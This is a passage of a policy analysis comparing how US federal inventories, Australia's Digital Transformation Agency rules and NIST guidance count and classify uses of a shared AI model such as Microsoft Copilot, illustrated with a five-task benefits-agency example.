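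Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which drew on interviews with current and former federal employees, reports that some agencies entered the statistical programming languages R and Stata as use cases, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. R does nothing until somebody writes a program in it. Similarly, what an assistant does depends on what people ask it to do, so the public learns very little about how an agency uses AI from an entry that gives only the assistant's name.

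### Two routes for reporting

OMB considers it "impracticable" to require a separate entry for every use of commercial software, but the law does not allow agencies to leave these uses out. Under the 2025 guidance, agencies therefore describe most use cases in individual entries and certify once a year which of twenty common tasks they use AI for.

Several of the twenty tasks are typical assistant work: writing first drafts, improving written communications, summarising long reports, generating code, making charts and searching for agency information. Others include transcribing meetings, sorting email, booking travel, editing images and unlocking a phone by face recognition. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, shows the result on its *AI Use Case Inventory* page, where the 2025 inventory has two files, "Individual Use Cases" and "Consolidated Use Cases". The 2024 inventory has only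 an individual file.

An agency must individually enter any high-impact use, even if it is one of the twenty tasks on the checklist. It must also individually enter any use that is not on the checklist, such as ranking job applicants.

The checklist changed what outsiders can learn about commercial AI. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. In 2024, agencies had to state for each entry whether it was one of 19 common commercial tasks. In 2025, they answered for the agency as a whole, in a separate file. The share of agencies that reported summarising long reports with commercial AI rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Some of this growth must be real, but part of it probably comes from the new format, because one answer now covers all of an agency's offices.

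In the same file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, and OMB did not ask them what data staff entered or who checked the results. Das and colleagues conclude that the individual uses of the most widespread federal AI are no longer recorded. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, as saying that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The assistant in the shared example is therefore ordinary in the federal government.

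Copilot also appears in the individual entries, where GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 that use some version of it. The same product can therefore be one checklist line at one agency and dozens of separate use cases at another, and a reader cannot tell whether the second agency uses it more or only describes its use more fully.

The checklist is a sensible way to deal with trivial uses. A separate public entry for every official who asks an assistant to shorten an email would benefit nobody and would make the important entries harder to find. But most of the tasks on the checklist describe an operation on text, while the harm depends on what the text is for. Summarising a transport study and summarising a claimant's medical file are the same operation. The list includes transcribing or summarising a virtual "meeting or interview", without distinguishing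 a staff meeting from an interview with an applicant for asylum. An official has to notice the difference and keep the riskier use off the checklist.

### The high-impact test

Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal, binding or otherwise significant consequences for certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to employment or credit, access to critical government services, and health and safety.

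OMB also presumes that some kinds of use are high-impact, including pre-employment screening, hiring and dismissal. An agency can rebut the presumption by deciding that a particular use does not meet the definition and notifying its chief AI officer in writing. Otherwise, the agency must either obtain a waiver or apply the minimum safeguards, such as testing, an impact assessment and a route of appeal.

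The most detailed official advice on the first part of the test concerns task 4 and comes from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) argues that agencies may be making hiring slower and worse by avoiding AI. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision.

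Kupor applies this even to AI that scores or ranks candidates. OPM presumes such a use to be high-impact, but typically does not consider it so if an authorised official reviews and certifies both the scoring plan and the results. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal", and says that an agency must still treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record. OPM developed this advice in consultation with OMB, and each agency remains responsible for its own decisions.

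On this reading, the class of a use depends on how an official works. Suppose two recruiters paste the same forty applications into the same assistant and receive the same ranking. One invites the top ten to interview. The other reads all forty applications and can justify each choice from the files. The first use is high-impact and the second probably is not, although an agency would list either one in its inventory as "ranking applicants". The agency can't tell them apart from that description, so it would have to check how recruiters reach their decisions, and keep checking, because a careful recruiter who gets more applications next month may just invite the top ten. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem by not lowering a system's class when a person reviews its output.

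OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo as help for "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed all AI in hiring was high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend some of them, strongly affecting who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum safeguards (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

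Others object to the words "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, said that whether AI is the principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", because AI usually informs a person who makes the decision. Friedler suggested that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

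Friedler's test would be easier to apply to an assistant, but it would cover far more. Any summary of a claimant's file that an official reads before deciding is part of the process, so much of task 1 would become high-impact in a benefits office. That may be right for summaries of medical evidence but excessive for summaries of the office's own guidance. OMB's narrower test avoids this, but it lets a poor summary influence a decision without any required testing, as long as the official also looks at the file.

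Agencies do not apply the test consistently either. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked a use as presumed high-impact but not high-impact in fact whenever its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis for a decision.

### A use has to be known before anyone can judge it

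An agency can certify drafting and summarising on the checklist without examining any instance of either, but it must report high-impact uses in individual entries. To judge whether a use is high-impact, someone has to know that it exists, what decision it feeds into and how closely the official reviews the output. Certifying the checklist produces none of this information, so the agency can write individual entries, which are meant to make risky uses visible, only for uses that someone there already knows about.

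The SBA had trouble inventorying even an organised pilot that its managers knew about. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. The managers disagreed, although the model could flag individual loans as fraudulent.

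The omission and the dispute over the rating are separate failures. A pilot belongs in the inventory whatever its rating, so the managers' view did not justify leaving it out. But an outsider could not have challenged the rating of an unlisted use. The inspector general recommended a process for collecting all the SBA's AI use cases and another for identifying the high-impact ones, and the agency agreed to both. A benefits officer's question to an assistant has no pilot, budget or project manager, so the collection process would have to be much broader to capture it.

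Old records may not help an agency prepare its inventory at the end of the year. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt or an answer may become one if, for example, an agency relies on it in a decision, but staff can destroy some of these records once they no longer need them. The agency may therefore have to rely on what employees remember and are willing to report.

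OMB could ask agencies how they looked for high-impact uses of their assistants, which would at least show whether they had looked. OMB appears not to have published guidance for the 2026 inventory by early December 2026. Unpublished guidance may exist, because OMB initially circulated the 2025 guidance only within the government, and it became public when FedScoop obtained a copy. Until new instructions appear, the 2025 guidance is the best evidence of how OMB wants agencies to report an assistant.

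### Following the same use from year to year

An inventory should also show whether a use has changed, become riskier or ended. Das and colleagues tested whether the federal inventories do this by trying to follow individual uses through the three releases, which contained 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. Each entry had 10 fields in the first release, 62 in the second and 36 in the third. Each release replaces the previous one without recording what changed.

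The researchers first had to decide which entries described the same use. They could not match any entries by identification number because the 2024 file had no such numbers, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number. OMB's guidance contributes to the problem by letting agencies remove the numbers from their public inventories.

The researchers therefore matched entries within each agency by title. For the entries still unmatched, a program scored the similarity of every possible pair, weighting the title at 72%, the description at 20% and the office name at 8%. The program then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and one researcher reviewed the plausible ones. For example, the reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, but rejected a match between a climate change assessment tool and an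 asset assessment tool.

This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, or about 62% of the 2024 entries. Only 150 uses could be followed through all three years. Agencies may have renamed, merged or split the unmatched entries, so these are not necessarily new or discontinued uses. In the public files, splitting one entry into three looks the same as ending one use and starting three others.

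In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting people's rights or safety, the categories that preceded "high-impact". In 2025, they classified 228 of these as high-impact and put the other 44, about one in six, in a lower category. They labeled 16 of the 44 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires none, and gave no reason for 18 of those. The agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for any of the 44.

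Changed rules may explain some of these moves. Brookings notes that under Biden the test covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which sounds broader than "principal basis". But Das and colleagues point out that the earlier definition also referred to a principal basis, so the change may have been smaller than it looks. The written justifications rarely make the reason for a move clear. All 32 from the Justice Department were the same sentence, which repeated the definition and said the use did not meet it. One was for LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described in identical words in both years.

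The clearest inconsistency concerns PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the Justice Department's 2025 inventory, which lists it twice, the Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Both of PATTERN's 2024 entries were classified as affecting people's rights. If each entry covers one scenario, the two ratings could both be right, because one office might use the scores for research and the other to make decisions about prisoners. But in that case we would expect the higher rating to come from the bureau that runs the prisons. According to Brookings, PATTERN has helped determine who is eligible for early release. The inventory gives no details of the safeguards.

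The study relies on what agencies wrote about their AI, without observing anyone using it, and its close reading concentrated on the riskier entries, where agencies had to answer the most questions. It cannot show how many officials use an assistant for an unreported high-impact task. But even a dedicated tool with its own entry can change class without a public explanation, as the study shows.

### Missing information about safeguards

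Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. A use missing one answer counts the same as a use missing all of them. The figure also includes uses for which an agency described a safeguard as "in process", so it is not the share of uses that had no safeguards.

Much of the missing information came from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which, according to GovExec, had 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Das and colleagues found that 102 of the high-impact uses in operation had a blank answer about potential impacts, and that 94 of these belonged to the VA. The VA also left every answer about staff training blank. Across all agencies, only 18.1% of the high-impact uses in operation had established training for the people who used them.

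Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, but had until 3 April to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. Several updated their entries around the April deadline. The VA completed its answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the others into categories that did not require answers. The 85% figure therefore dates from a period when entries were still changing. Better figures later would not prove that protection had improved, because an agency can also remove a blank answer by reclassifying the use.

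### Why the published totals differ

Brookings reports that the number of entries in federal AI inventories grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025, while GovExec reports growth of 105%. Both use essentially the same 2025 total, which GovExec gives as 3,611, but they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec uses 1,757, while Brookings' percentage corresponds to 2,133. GovExec's 2024 total is close to the one OMB first published in December 2024, before late submissions raised the count, as FedScoop reported. The 69% figure is better because it is based on a more complete 2024 inventory.

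Even that does not measure how much more AI the government used. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use had not changed much, and that it was now reporting research and development uses it had previously left out. The checklist, on the other hand, may have held the total down by letting agencies report everyday uses without adding entries.

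The number of agencies also varies. Brookings counted 41 with individual use cases, while GovExec refers to 56 "submitting agencies" without explaining the figure. GovExec may have included agencies that submitted only a checklist or reported no AI. The commercial file covered 45 agencies, so if that count and Brookings's are both right, at least four agencies submitted only a checklist. Their staff may use assistants every day, but the government's total of 3,611 use cases includes nothing from them.

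### The shared assistant in a federal agency

Suppose the public body in the shared example is a federal agency that pays benefits. Its 10,000 employees use the assistant for the same five tasks, which the agency would report as follows:

| Task | Where it belongs | What the agency reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise reports | Checklist | That it uses commercial AI for this task |
| 2. Draft letters | Checklist | That it uses commercial AI for this task |
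| 3. Write code | Checklist | That it uses commercial AI for this task |
| 4. Rank job applicants | Individual entry | Purpose, outputs and risk class, with safeguards if high-impact |
| 5. Get advice on refusing benefit claims | Individual entry | Purpose, outputs and risk class, with safeguards if high-impact |

The agency reports the first three tasks by ticking them on a checklist. It does not have to state how many employees perform them, what information they enter or who checks the results. This is reasonable for most letters and reports, and it gives the IT department little reason to investigate further.

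Tasks 4 and 5 are not on the checklist, so they need individual entries even if the agency decides they are not high-impact. OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so the agency would have to apply the safeguards or record why the recruiters' own review means task 4 does not meet the definition. Task 5 affects access to government benefits, and it is high-impact if the officer bases a refusal mainly on the assistant's advice. The agency must first find out that staff use the assistant for these tasks. If no recruiter or benefits officer reports it, the inventory will list only summarising, drafting and coding.

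A dedicated product is more likely to get an entry. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory includes an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" that it rates as high-impact. Das and colleagues found that the tool was already in use, but the department had written that it would identify potential impacts during a later assessment. Still, the public knows that the tool exists and can ask for the assessment. If a recruiter ranks applicants with a general-purpose assistant instead, the inventory may have no entry for them to ask about.

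The unit in the US system is a scenario, and the agency decides what it covers. No particular person has to be responsible for it. Each entry includes a contact address, which the agency may replace with a general inquiries address in the public version. The chief AI officer receives the decisions on whether uses presumed to be high-impact actually are. A new purchase or pilot should lead to a new entry, and agencies review the whole list each year. Under a literal reading of the definition, a new kind of prompt also creates a new scenario, but nothing in the reporting process alerts the agency to it.

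The US unit has an advantage over the AI Act's when an agency finds a dangerous use. The agency can stop recruiters from ranking applicants and let everyone else continue to draft letters, because the safeguards apply to the use and not to the whole assistant. Enforcing that decision is harder, because the recruiters still have the assistant and the applications. A recruiter who asks for a "summary" of all the candidates, with the strongest first, is asking for a ranking, but the request sounds very much like an item on the checklist.

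## Australia and other governments: one complex use case or several separate ones

Australia's federal government has a written rule for counting the uses of a general-purpose assistant, with Microsoft Copilot as its example. An agency may treat the assistant as one complex use case and manage all of it according to its highest risk, or it may treat each use separately. As a result, 10,000 licences for the same product can produce one register entry or dozens. By contrast, the EU's rules leave the boundary of a use case mainly to the supplier, and the US rules put everyday tasks on a checklist.

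The rule is part of version 2.0 of the government's policy for the responsible use of AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) wrote. According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), this version took effect on 15 December 2025. The policy is binding on federal departments and the other agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, but not on the Department of Defence or the intelligence services.

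### Which uses are in scope

In the policy's appendices, the Digital Transformation Agency defines an AI use case as "a specific application of an AI system or systems" to meet objectives or carry out tasks. Like OMB's "specific scenario", the definition gives no test for telling one use from another. But the appendices add that one system can have several applications, which may differ in purpose, function and risk, so a use case is not the same thing as a product.

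Most of the duties apply only to uses that are in scope. A use is in scope if at least one of these statements is true:

- Its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment.
- The public could deal with the AI directly, or feel significant effects from its output, without human review.
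- Its designers meant it to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA has designated it as an elevated risk.

The criterion about administrative decisions covers more than the US test. Suppose a benefits officer refuses a claim mainly because of what is in the file, and the assistant's advice is one influence among several. The advice is probably not "a principal basis" for the refusal, but it may still have materially influenced it.

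Task 5 in the shared example is therefore in scope. Task 4 almost certainly is too, because job applications contain personal information and the DTA tells agencies to look carefully at recruitment. The policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checks and web searches with AI features. It also exempts early experiments, but only if they risk no harm to anyone, add no privacy or security risk and do not commit the agency to going ahead. A recruiter's trial of the assistant on forty real applications is not exempt.

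The criterion about personal information is hard to apply to an AI assistant. The full version of Copilot can draw on a user's email, chat messages, calendar and meeting transcripts, according to guidance for Western Australia's state agencies (WA Government, 2025). Read literally, the criterion could bring everything staff do with that version into scope, including shortening a memo. The DTA probably did not intend this, since it exempts incidental uses, but the appendices do not rule it out.

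Each in-scope use must have an accountable use case owner. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, the owner registers the use, makes sure its impact is assessed, monitors it and updates the assessment when something important changes. An agency can split the role, between its business and technology areas, for example. The register must include the owner's name, a description of the use, the criteria that brought it into scope, and ratings for its inherent risk (before safeguards) and residual risk (after safeguards).

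Agencies must share the register with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) every six months but do not have to publish it. The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* gives them 12 months from the start of the policy, until 15 December 2026, to appoint owners and create the register. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* gives them until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed.

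### The Copilot rule applied to five tasks

An agency that groups the uses of an assistant must take the actions "appropriate for the highest level of risk", while one that separates them acts on the risk of each use. Suppose the public body in the shared example is an Australian benefits agency. Suppose also that tasks 1 to 3 involve only ordinary documents and are out of scope, and that the agency rates task 4 as medium-risk and task 5 as high-risk.

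| | Uses grouped | Uses separated |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of whether a use is in scope | One | Five |
| Register entries | One | Two, for tasks 4 and 5 |
| Accountable owners | One | Two |
| Impact assessments | One, covering all five tasks | Two |
| High-risk duties apply to | The whole assistant | Task 5 |
| When staff find a new task | The agency updates the assessment | The agency checks the new use and may have to register it |

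An assessment takes work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) has 12 sections and runs to more than 40 pages. According to the same agency's *Basic information*, each assessment needs an owner, an officer to complete it and another with the authority to approve it. Two assessments are manageable, but 10,000 employees will use the model for more than five tasks. If 200 teams each came up with three uses, an agency that treats each use separately would have to document 600 checks before it knew how many uses needed an entry.

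Separation also creates more work when the supplier changes its product. If Microsoft replaces the model inside Copilot, an agency with thirty entries may have to review all thirty assessments for the same change, while an agency with one entry has only one to review.

Grouping tasks into one use case reduces paperwork but loses detail. Recording only the highest risk rating doesn't show which safeguards are needed, because two tasks with the same rating can need quite different ones. Requiring benefits officers to check the assistant's advice against the legislation does nothing about bias in a ranking of job applicants. The single owner may also be someone in IT who cannot judge either task. The DTA would receive one high-risk entry for an assistant, which might not show that recruiters were using it.

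Treating the two tasks as separate use cases still misses uses that nobody reports, as the US inventory does. It can also miss summaries of claimants' files if the agency has put "summarising reports" out of scope. The policy requires agencies to look again at an out-of-scope use when its scope or usage changes materially, but an official who summarises a claimant's file may not think that anything has changed.

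Both approaches require agencies to finish an assessment before deployment, which is as impractical for a single prompt as it is under the AI Act. Grouping at least makes a harmless new task easier to report, because the agency only has to add a line to an existing assessment. Reporting a dangerous task is harder if the agency has given the assistant a low risk rating, because that one task would raise the rating for everyone who uses the assistant.

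### Too strict for drafting, or too easy to understate

An agency that groups its uses together and rates their risk honestly might therefore impose rules meant for benefit decisions on people who only draft letters. A less careful agency might understate the highest risk to avoid imposing those rules on them.

Over-regulation is the smaller problem. For a high-risk use, the agency must report its reasons to the official accountable for AI, put a board or senior executive in charge, notify the DTA and review the use at least once a year. Managers do this work, and it would hardly affect someone drafting a letter. Safeguards that the agency adds can affect that person more. If a second officer has to check every output because benefit decisions need it, an ordinary letter will take twice as long. The agency could set different safeguards for different tasks within the one entry, but that would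 involve much of the work of separating them.

Understating the risk is harder to prevent, because the policy does not specify which use sets the "highest level of risk". It could be the riskiest use the agency has approved, the riskiest it knows about or the riskiest the assistant makes possible. An agency that forbids tasks 4 and 5 can say that it uses the assistant only for drafting and summarising, and rate the risk on that basis, even if its recruiters ignore the ban. This has much the same effect as a supplier's exclusion under the EU's AI Act.

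Western Australia, whose state agencies follow their own policy, shows how such a rating comes about. The WA Government has completed a sample self-assessment for agencies that want Copilot, treating the product as one project for summarising, coding, drafting and communication. It rates the risks of bias, harm and overreliance as low because staff will learn to check the output and "AI will not be used in decision making". For the same reason, it marks the requirement to give affected people a way to seek review as not applicable. Yet the form classes recruitment and access to assistance benefits as high-risk areas that need board oversight, so an agency that disclosed tasks 4 and 5 would get a very different result.

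The low rating is reasonable if staff really keep Copilot out of decisions. But the same guidance suggests that staff share their use cases in a discussion forum and that agencies collect useful prompts in a library, so new uses were evidently expected after approval. The guidance also says that users may forget to review the output or rely on it too much. The rating therefore depends partly on a prediction of how thousands of people will behave.

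The federal policy is stricter in one respect, because it bases its high-risk duties on the inherent risk rating, while the Western Australian form records only the residual risk. An agency therefore cannot avoid the federal duties by promising to train its staff. But banning use of the assistant for decisions does lower the inherent rating, because it changes the description of the use itself.

### What Australian agencies do

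Agencies must publish a statement about how they use AI. By June 2026, 112 of the 126 federal agencies on the tracker in ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* had published one, and 11 were exempt. The statements are the agencies' own accounts, and most of those discussed here date from before the deadline for registers, so they are better evidence of what agencies intend than of what staff type into AI tools.

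The DTA's own statement comes close to grouping several uses into one. The text, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, was last updated two weeks before the new policy took effect. Its only two use cases are "workplace productivity through the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot" and an AI-assisted evaluation of applications from suppliers. The Copilot entry covers summarising, drafting and data analysis, and includes the claim that staff can "make more informed decisions". If those decisions affect people or companies outside the agency, the use may belong under decision-making rather than productivity.

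The Department of Finance combines the two approaches. According to the department's statement, reproduced in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Finance*, staff have standing approval for low-risk uses such as drafting emails with Copilot. For anything beyond the central approvals, they must complete an impact assessment and register the use. The department does not approve any use whose risk remains medium or high after safeguards. If it had grouped all uses of Copilot under one entry, a single task above that limit would have blocked Copilot for the entire department, or given managers a strong reason to leave the task out of the description.

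A list that the Department of Finance (2026) released under freedom of information law shows 34 active use cases with an accountable owner on 31 May 2026, and 26 of the owners were senior executives. Eleven entries have "drafting" in their names, including separate ones for the annual report, policy costing agreements and the minutes of an executive committee. Most of these would share a single line on the US checklist. Other names, such as "Governance productivity", could cover many different uses. The list does not name the tools, so some entries may concern software other than Copilot.

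IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports on the department's internal guidance, which was also released under freedom of information law. Under the guidance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which tool staff may use. They may use public chatbots and the free Copilot Chat only for non-sensitive information. To put sensitive or protected information into the full version of Copilot, in the mode that works inside the department's own systems, they need a registered use case.

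Officials can apply this rule more easily than a test of risk, because they usually know how a document is classified. But a rule about personal information might miss a consequential use, such as a benefits officer describing a claimant's circumstances without a name and asking whether they justify a refusal. The Department of Finance covers this gap by separately requiring people to make the final decisions. IDM found that the March 2026 version of the guidance required broader registration for personal information used with Copilot, while the April version required consultation with the privacy team instead. Some uses may now go to the privacy team without being registered.

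The health department has given Copilot Chat to all staff, but its statement, in ANU Cybernetics' *Department of Health and Aged Care*, limits Copilot and other AI tools to "certain approved use cases in our use case register". One other agency's statement contains the same sentence. Under this rule, a recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants without an approved entry is in breach, which is clearer than arguing afterwards over whether the purpose has changed. Someone still has to notice the breach. The department also lets staff use AI to summarise information for advice to decision makers, so an approved summary could come quite close to task 5.

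Other agencies use different units. ANU Cybernetics' trackers show that Treasury endorses products (Copilot and Copilot Chat), while the environment department's "use case register" collects information on AI "solutions". External Reporting Australia, where all staff have Copilot, assesses and registers each use, according to APS AI Tracker's *External Reporting Australia*. The Department of Social Services, where advice on welfare payments matters most, was still planning its register in early 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

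### Registers in 72 countries

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government but only three had a mandatory repository of use cases. The paper compares 8,368 records from national and international registers covering 72 countries. Some registers list systems, others use cases and others applications, so the paper does not treat the number of records as a measure of how much AI a government uses. The US inventory has 27 times as many records as the British register, which has 133, but the US government does not necessarily have 27 times as many uses.

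The registers also record different information. They all include a name and a responsible organisation, but only the Dutch and US registers have a field for risks, and only the US register has one for appeals. Having more fields did not make the records more complete. On average, US agencies had filled in 54.9% of the available fields, while Argentina's register had only five fields and no gaps.

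The British records were almost completely filled in, but Das and Guha could confirm only six matches between them and the 135 British records in Public Sector Tech Watch, an international catalogue of government AI. Differences in names, update times and units may partly explain the small overlap, since one system in one list can appear as several uses in another. They had to leave out Australia's federal library of use cases because only members can see it.

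AI assistants widen these differences. In its data protection assessment of Copilot, Denmark's government IT agency, Statens It, divides the product into numbered use cases. Western Australia's register can record it as one project. State agencies there assess a "use case" or "project" and send the form to the WA Government for inclusion in the register. The sample self-assessment for Copilot is already filled in. If thirty agencies submitted it with few changes, the register would gain thirty nearly identical entries. Readers could learn from them which agencies had bought Copilot, but very little about how staff used it.

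## NIST guidance: the system in its context of use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to list their AI systems and document the purposes and settings of each one. A public body can therefore keep a single entry for its assistant and describe several uses under it. But NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and NIST gives no rule for telling one setting from another, whereas Australian agencies have two official ways to count use cases.

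NIST is a research and standards body within the Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. Its AI publications use different units of analysis. The main framework covers a system in its context of use, a later taxonomy divides use into human activities, and a planned set of security guidelines treats all internal use of a generative assistant as one use case.

### The framework and its revision

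The main guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which appeared two months after ChatGPT. It has four functions, in which an organisation sets policies and responsibilities (govern), establishes what a system is for and whom it may affect (map), tests and monitors it (measure), and acts on the risks it finds (manage). Each function has numbered subcategories, which describe desired outcomes and leave the organisation to decide how to achieve them.

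In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described the framework as "being revised" in June 2026, and the 2023 version appears to have still been current in early December. The subcategories on inventories, purposes and tasks mention none of these subjects, so the instruction gives NIST no reason to change them.

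The framework has also kept its name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it does not apply to documents already published.

### One system with many purposes

Three subcategories largely determine the unit. The first, GOVERN 1.6, is about counting. In the wording of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation should have "mechanisms" to "inventory AI systems", with resources that match its risk priorities. The inventory therefore lists systems, and an assistant with 10,000 users is one entry, just like the council's CV program. (US federal agencies also have to list use cases, but that duty comes from the White House budget office.)

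MAP 1.1 adds detail that such an entry lacks. The organisation should understand and document the system's intended purposes, its potentially beneficial uses, the laws and expectations that apply, and the settings where people will use it. It should also consider the types of users and the effects on individuals, communities and society. NIST uses the plurals "purposes" and "settings", so it evidently expects that one system may have several. For task 4, the public body would record that recruiters use the assistant, that it affects job applicants and that discrimination law applies. For task 2, a sentence about letters might be enough.

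Under MAP 2.1, the organisation should define "the specific tasks" the system will support and the methods it uses, such as classifiers, generative models or recommenders. This is easy for the CV program, which has one task and one method. The assistant also has one method, but its list of tasks grows whenever an employee thinks of a new use for it.

The timing makes this harder. NIST expects an organisation to learn enough from mapping to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about deploying the system. At that point, the public body in the shared example knows only that it wants help with office work.

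But NIST also asks organisations to anticipate the risks of uses beyond the intended ones. When an IT department approves the assistant for office work, it should therefore consider what would happen if a recruiter pasted in forty job applications. It would still have to consider this if the stated purpose excluded recruitment. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, a supplier's exclusion can keep the whole assistant out of the high-risk class.

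Organisations should also repeat the mapping as the context, capabilities and risks change. NIST does not name an event that should prompt this.

How an organisation defines its contexts of use also affects what it tests. Under MEASURE 2.3, it should demonstrate the system's performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. If the public body has documented only one context, "office work", it could reasonably test the assistant on reports and letters. It would learn almost nothing from good results about whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly. If it had documented recruitment as a separate context, it would have to test the ranking.

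NIST's guidance on ownership is looser than Australia's, which requires a named owner for each in-scope use. NIST asks organisations to document roles clearly and senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. It does not ask for a separate owner for each system or context, so a single executive could be responsible for the assistant and everything staff do with it.

### Why the Generative AI Profile covers every sector

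NIST adapts the framework to particular circumstances through two main kinds of profile. A use-case profile applies the framework to a specific setting or application; NIST's examples are hiring and fair housing. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or business process that many sectors share, such as the use of large language models. A recruiter could use a hiring profile for task 4 with either the CV program or the assistant, because the profile would be defined by the decision rather than the software.

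The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024, covers a technology used in many settings. NIST calls it a "cross-sectoral profile". The same model can write a hospital's letters and a bank's code, so NIST organised the document around twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false information as fact. About 35 pages of suggested actions follow, arranged by the framework's subcategories.

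Under GOVERN 1.6, NIST suggests adding generative systems to the inventory and recording details such as the underlying model, its version and who oversees the system. It also suggests that organisations define any exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. An exemption makes sense for a button that shortens an email, but a broad one could remove an organisation's most widely used assistant from its inventory, because Microsoft offers Copilot inside its word processor and email program.

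The profile also distinguishes three levels at which risks can arise:

- **Model or system.** The weakness is in the technology and can appear in any task. A model that invents facts may do so in a letter, a summary or a piece of advice.
- **Application.** The risk comes from a specific use, as when an invented fact in the summary of a claimant's file costs the claimant their income.
- **Ecosystem.** The risk extends beyond any one system or organisation. If many employers rank applicants with the same model, the same people may be turned down everywhere.

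A use-case entry suits the application level. At the model level, separate entries would duplicate work, because an organisation could test once for invented facts and apply much of what it learns to all five tasks. At the ecosystem level, no organisation's inventory is enough, however finely it divides the uses, because the harm depends on what other employers do.

In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a narrower profile, which would guide operators of critical infrastructure. This is closer to a particular setting, although those who run power grids have quite different uses for AI from those who run water systems.

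### Dividing use by human activity

NIST's most systematic attempt to classify uses is *AI Use Taxonomy* (AI 200-1), by Theofanos, Choong and Jensen (2024). They define 16 activities, each describing what an AI system contributes to a person's goal. They started from common uses in industry, refined the list, and checked it against NIST's own AI projects and lists of AI projects across the federal government.

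They define a task as a set of activities that someone undertakes to achieve a specific goal, so one task can combine several. Applied to the shared example, their definitions give roughly this result:

| Task | Main activity | Other activities it may involve |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise reports | Content synthesis | Information retrieval |
| 2. Draft letters | Content creation | Personalisation |
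| 3. Write code | Content creation | Detection, if the assistant looks for errors |
| 4. Rank job applicants | Recommendation | Prediction, content synthesis |
| 5. Get advice on refusing benefit claims | Recommendation | Information retrieval, content synthesis |

Tasks 4 and 5 could also count as decision making, which the taxonomy defines as selecting a course of action from among the alternatives. The label depends on what the person does with the output, as it does under the US test for high-impact uses.

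The taxonomy separates the two consequential tasks from drafting and coding, and an official could apply it without knowing any law. But Theofanos and colleagues made it independent of the field in which people use the AI, so that what researchers learn about testing recommendations in one field might help in another. Their examples of recommendation include suggesting purchases and suggesting responses for customer service, so advice to refuse a benefit claim belongs in the same category as advice to buy a product. Like the US checklist, the taxonomy also does not distinguish summaries by their purpose.

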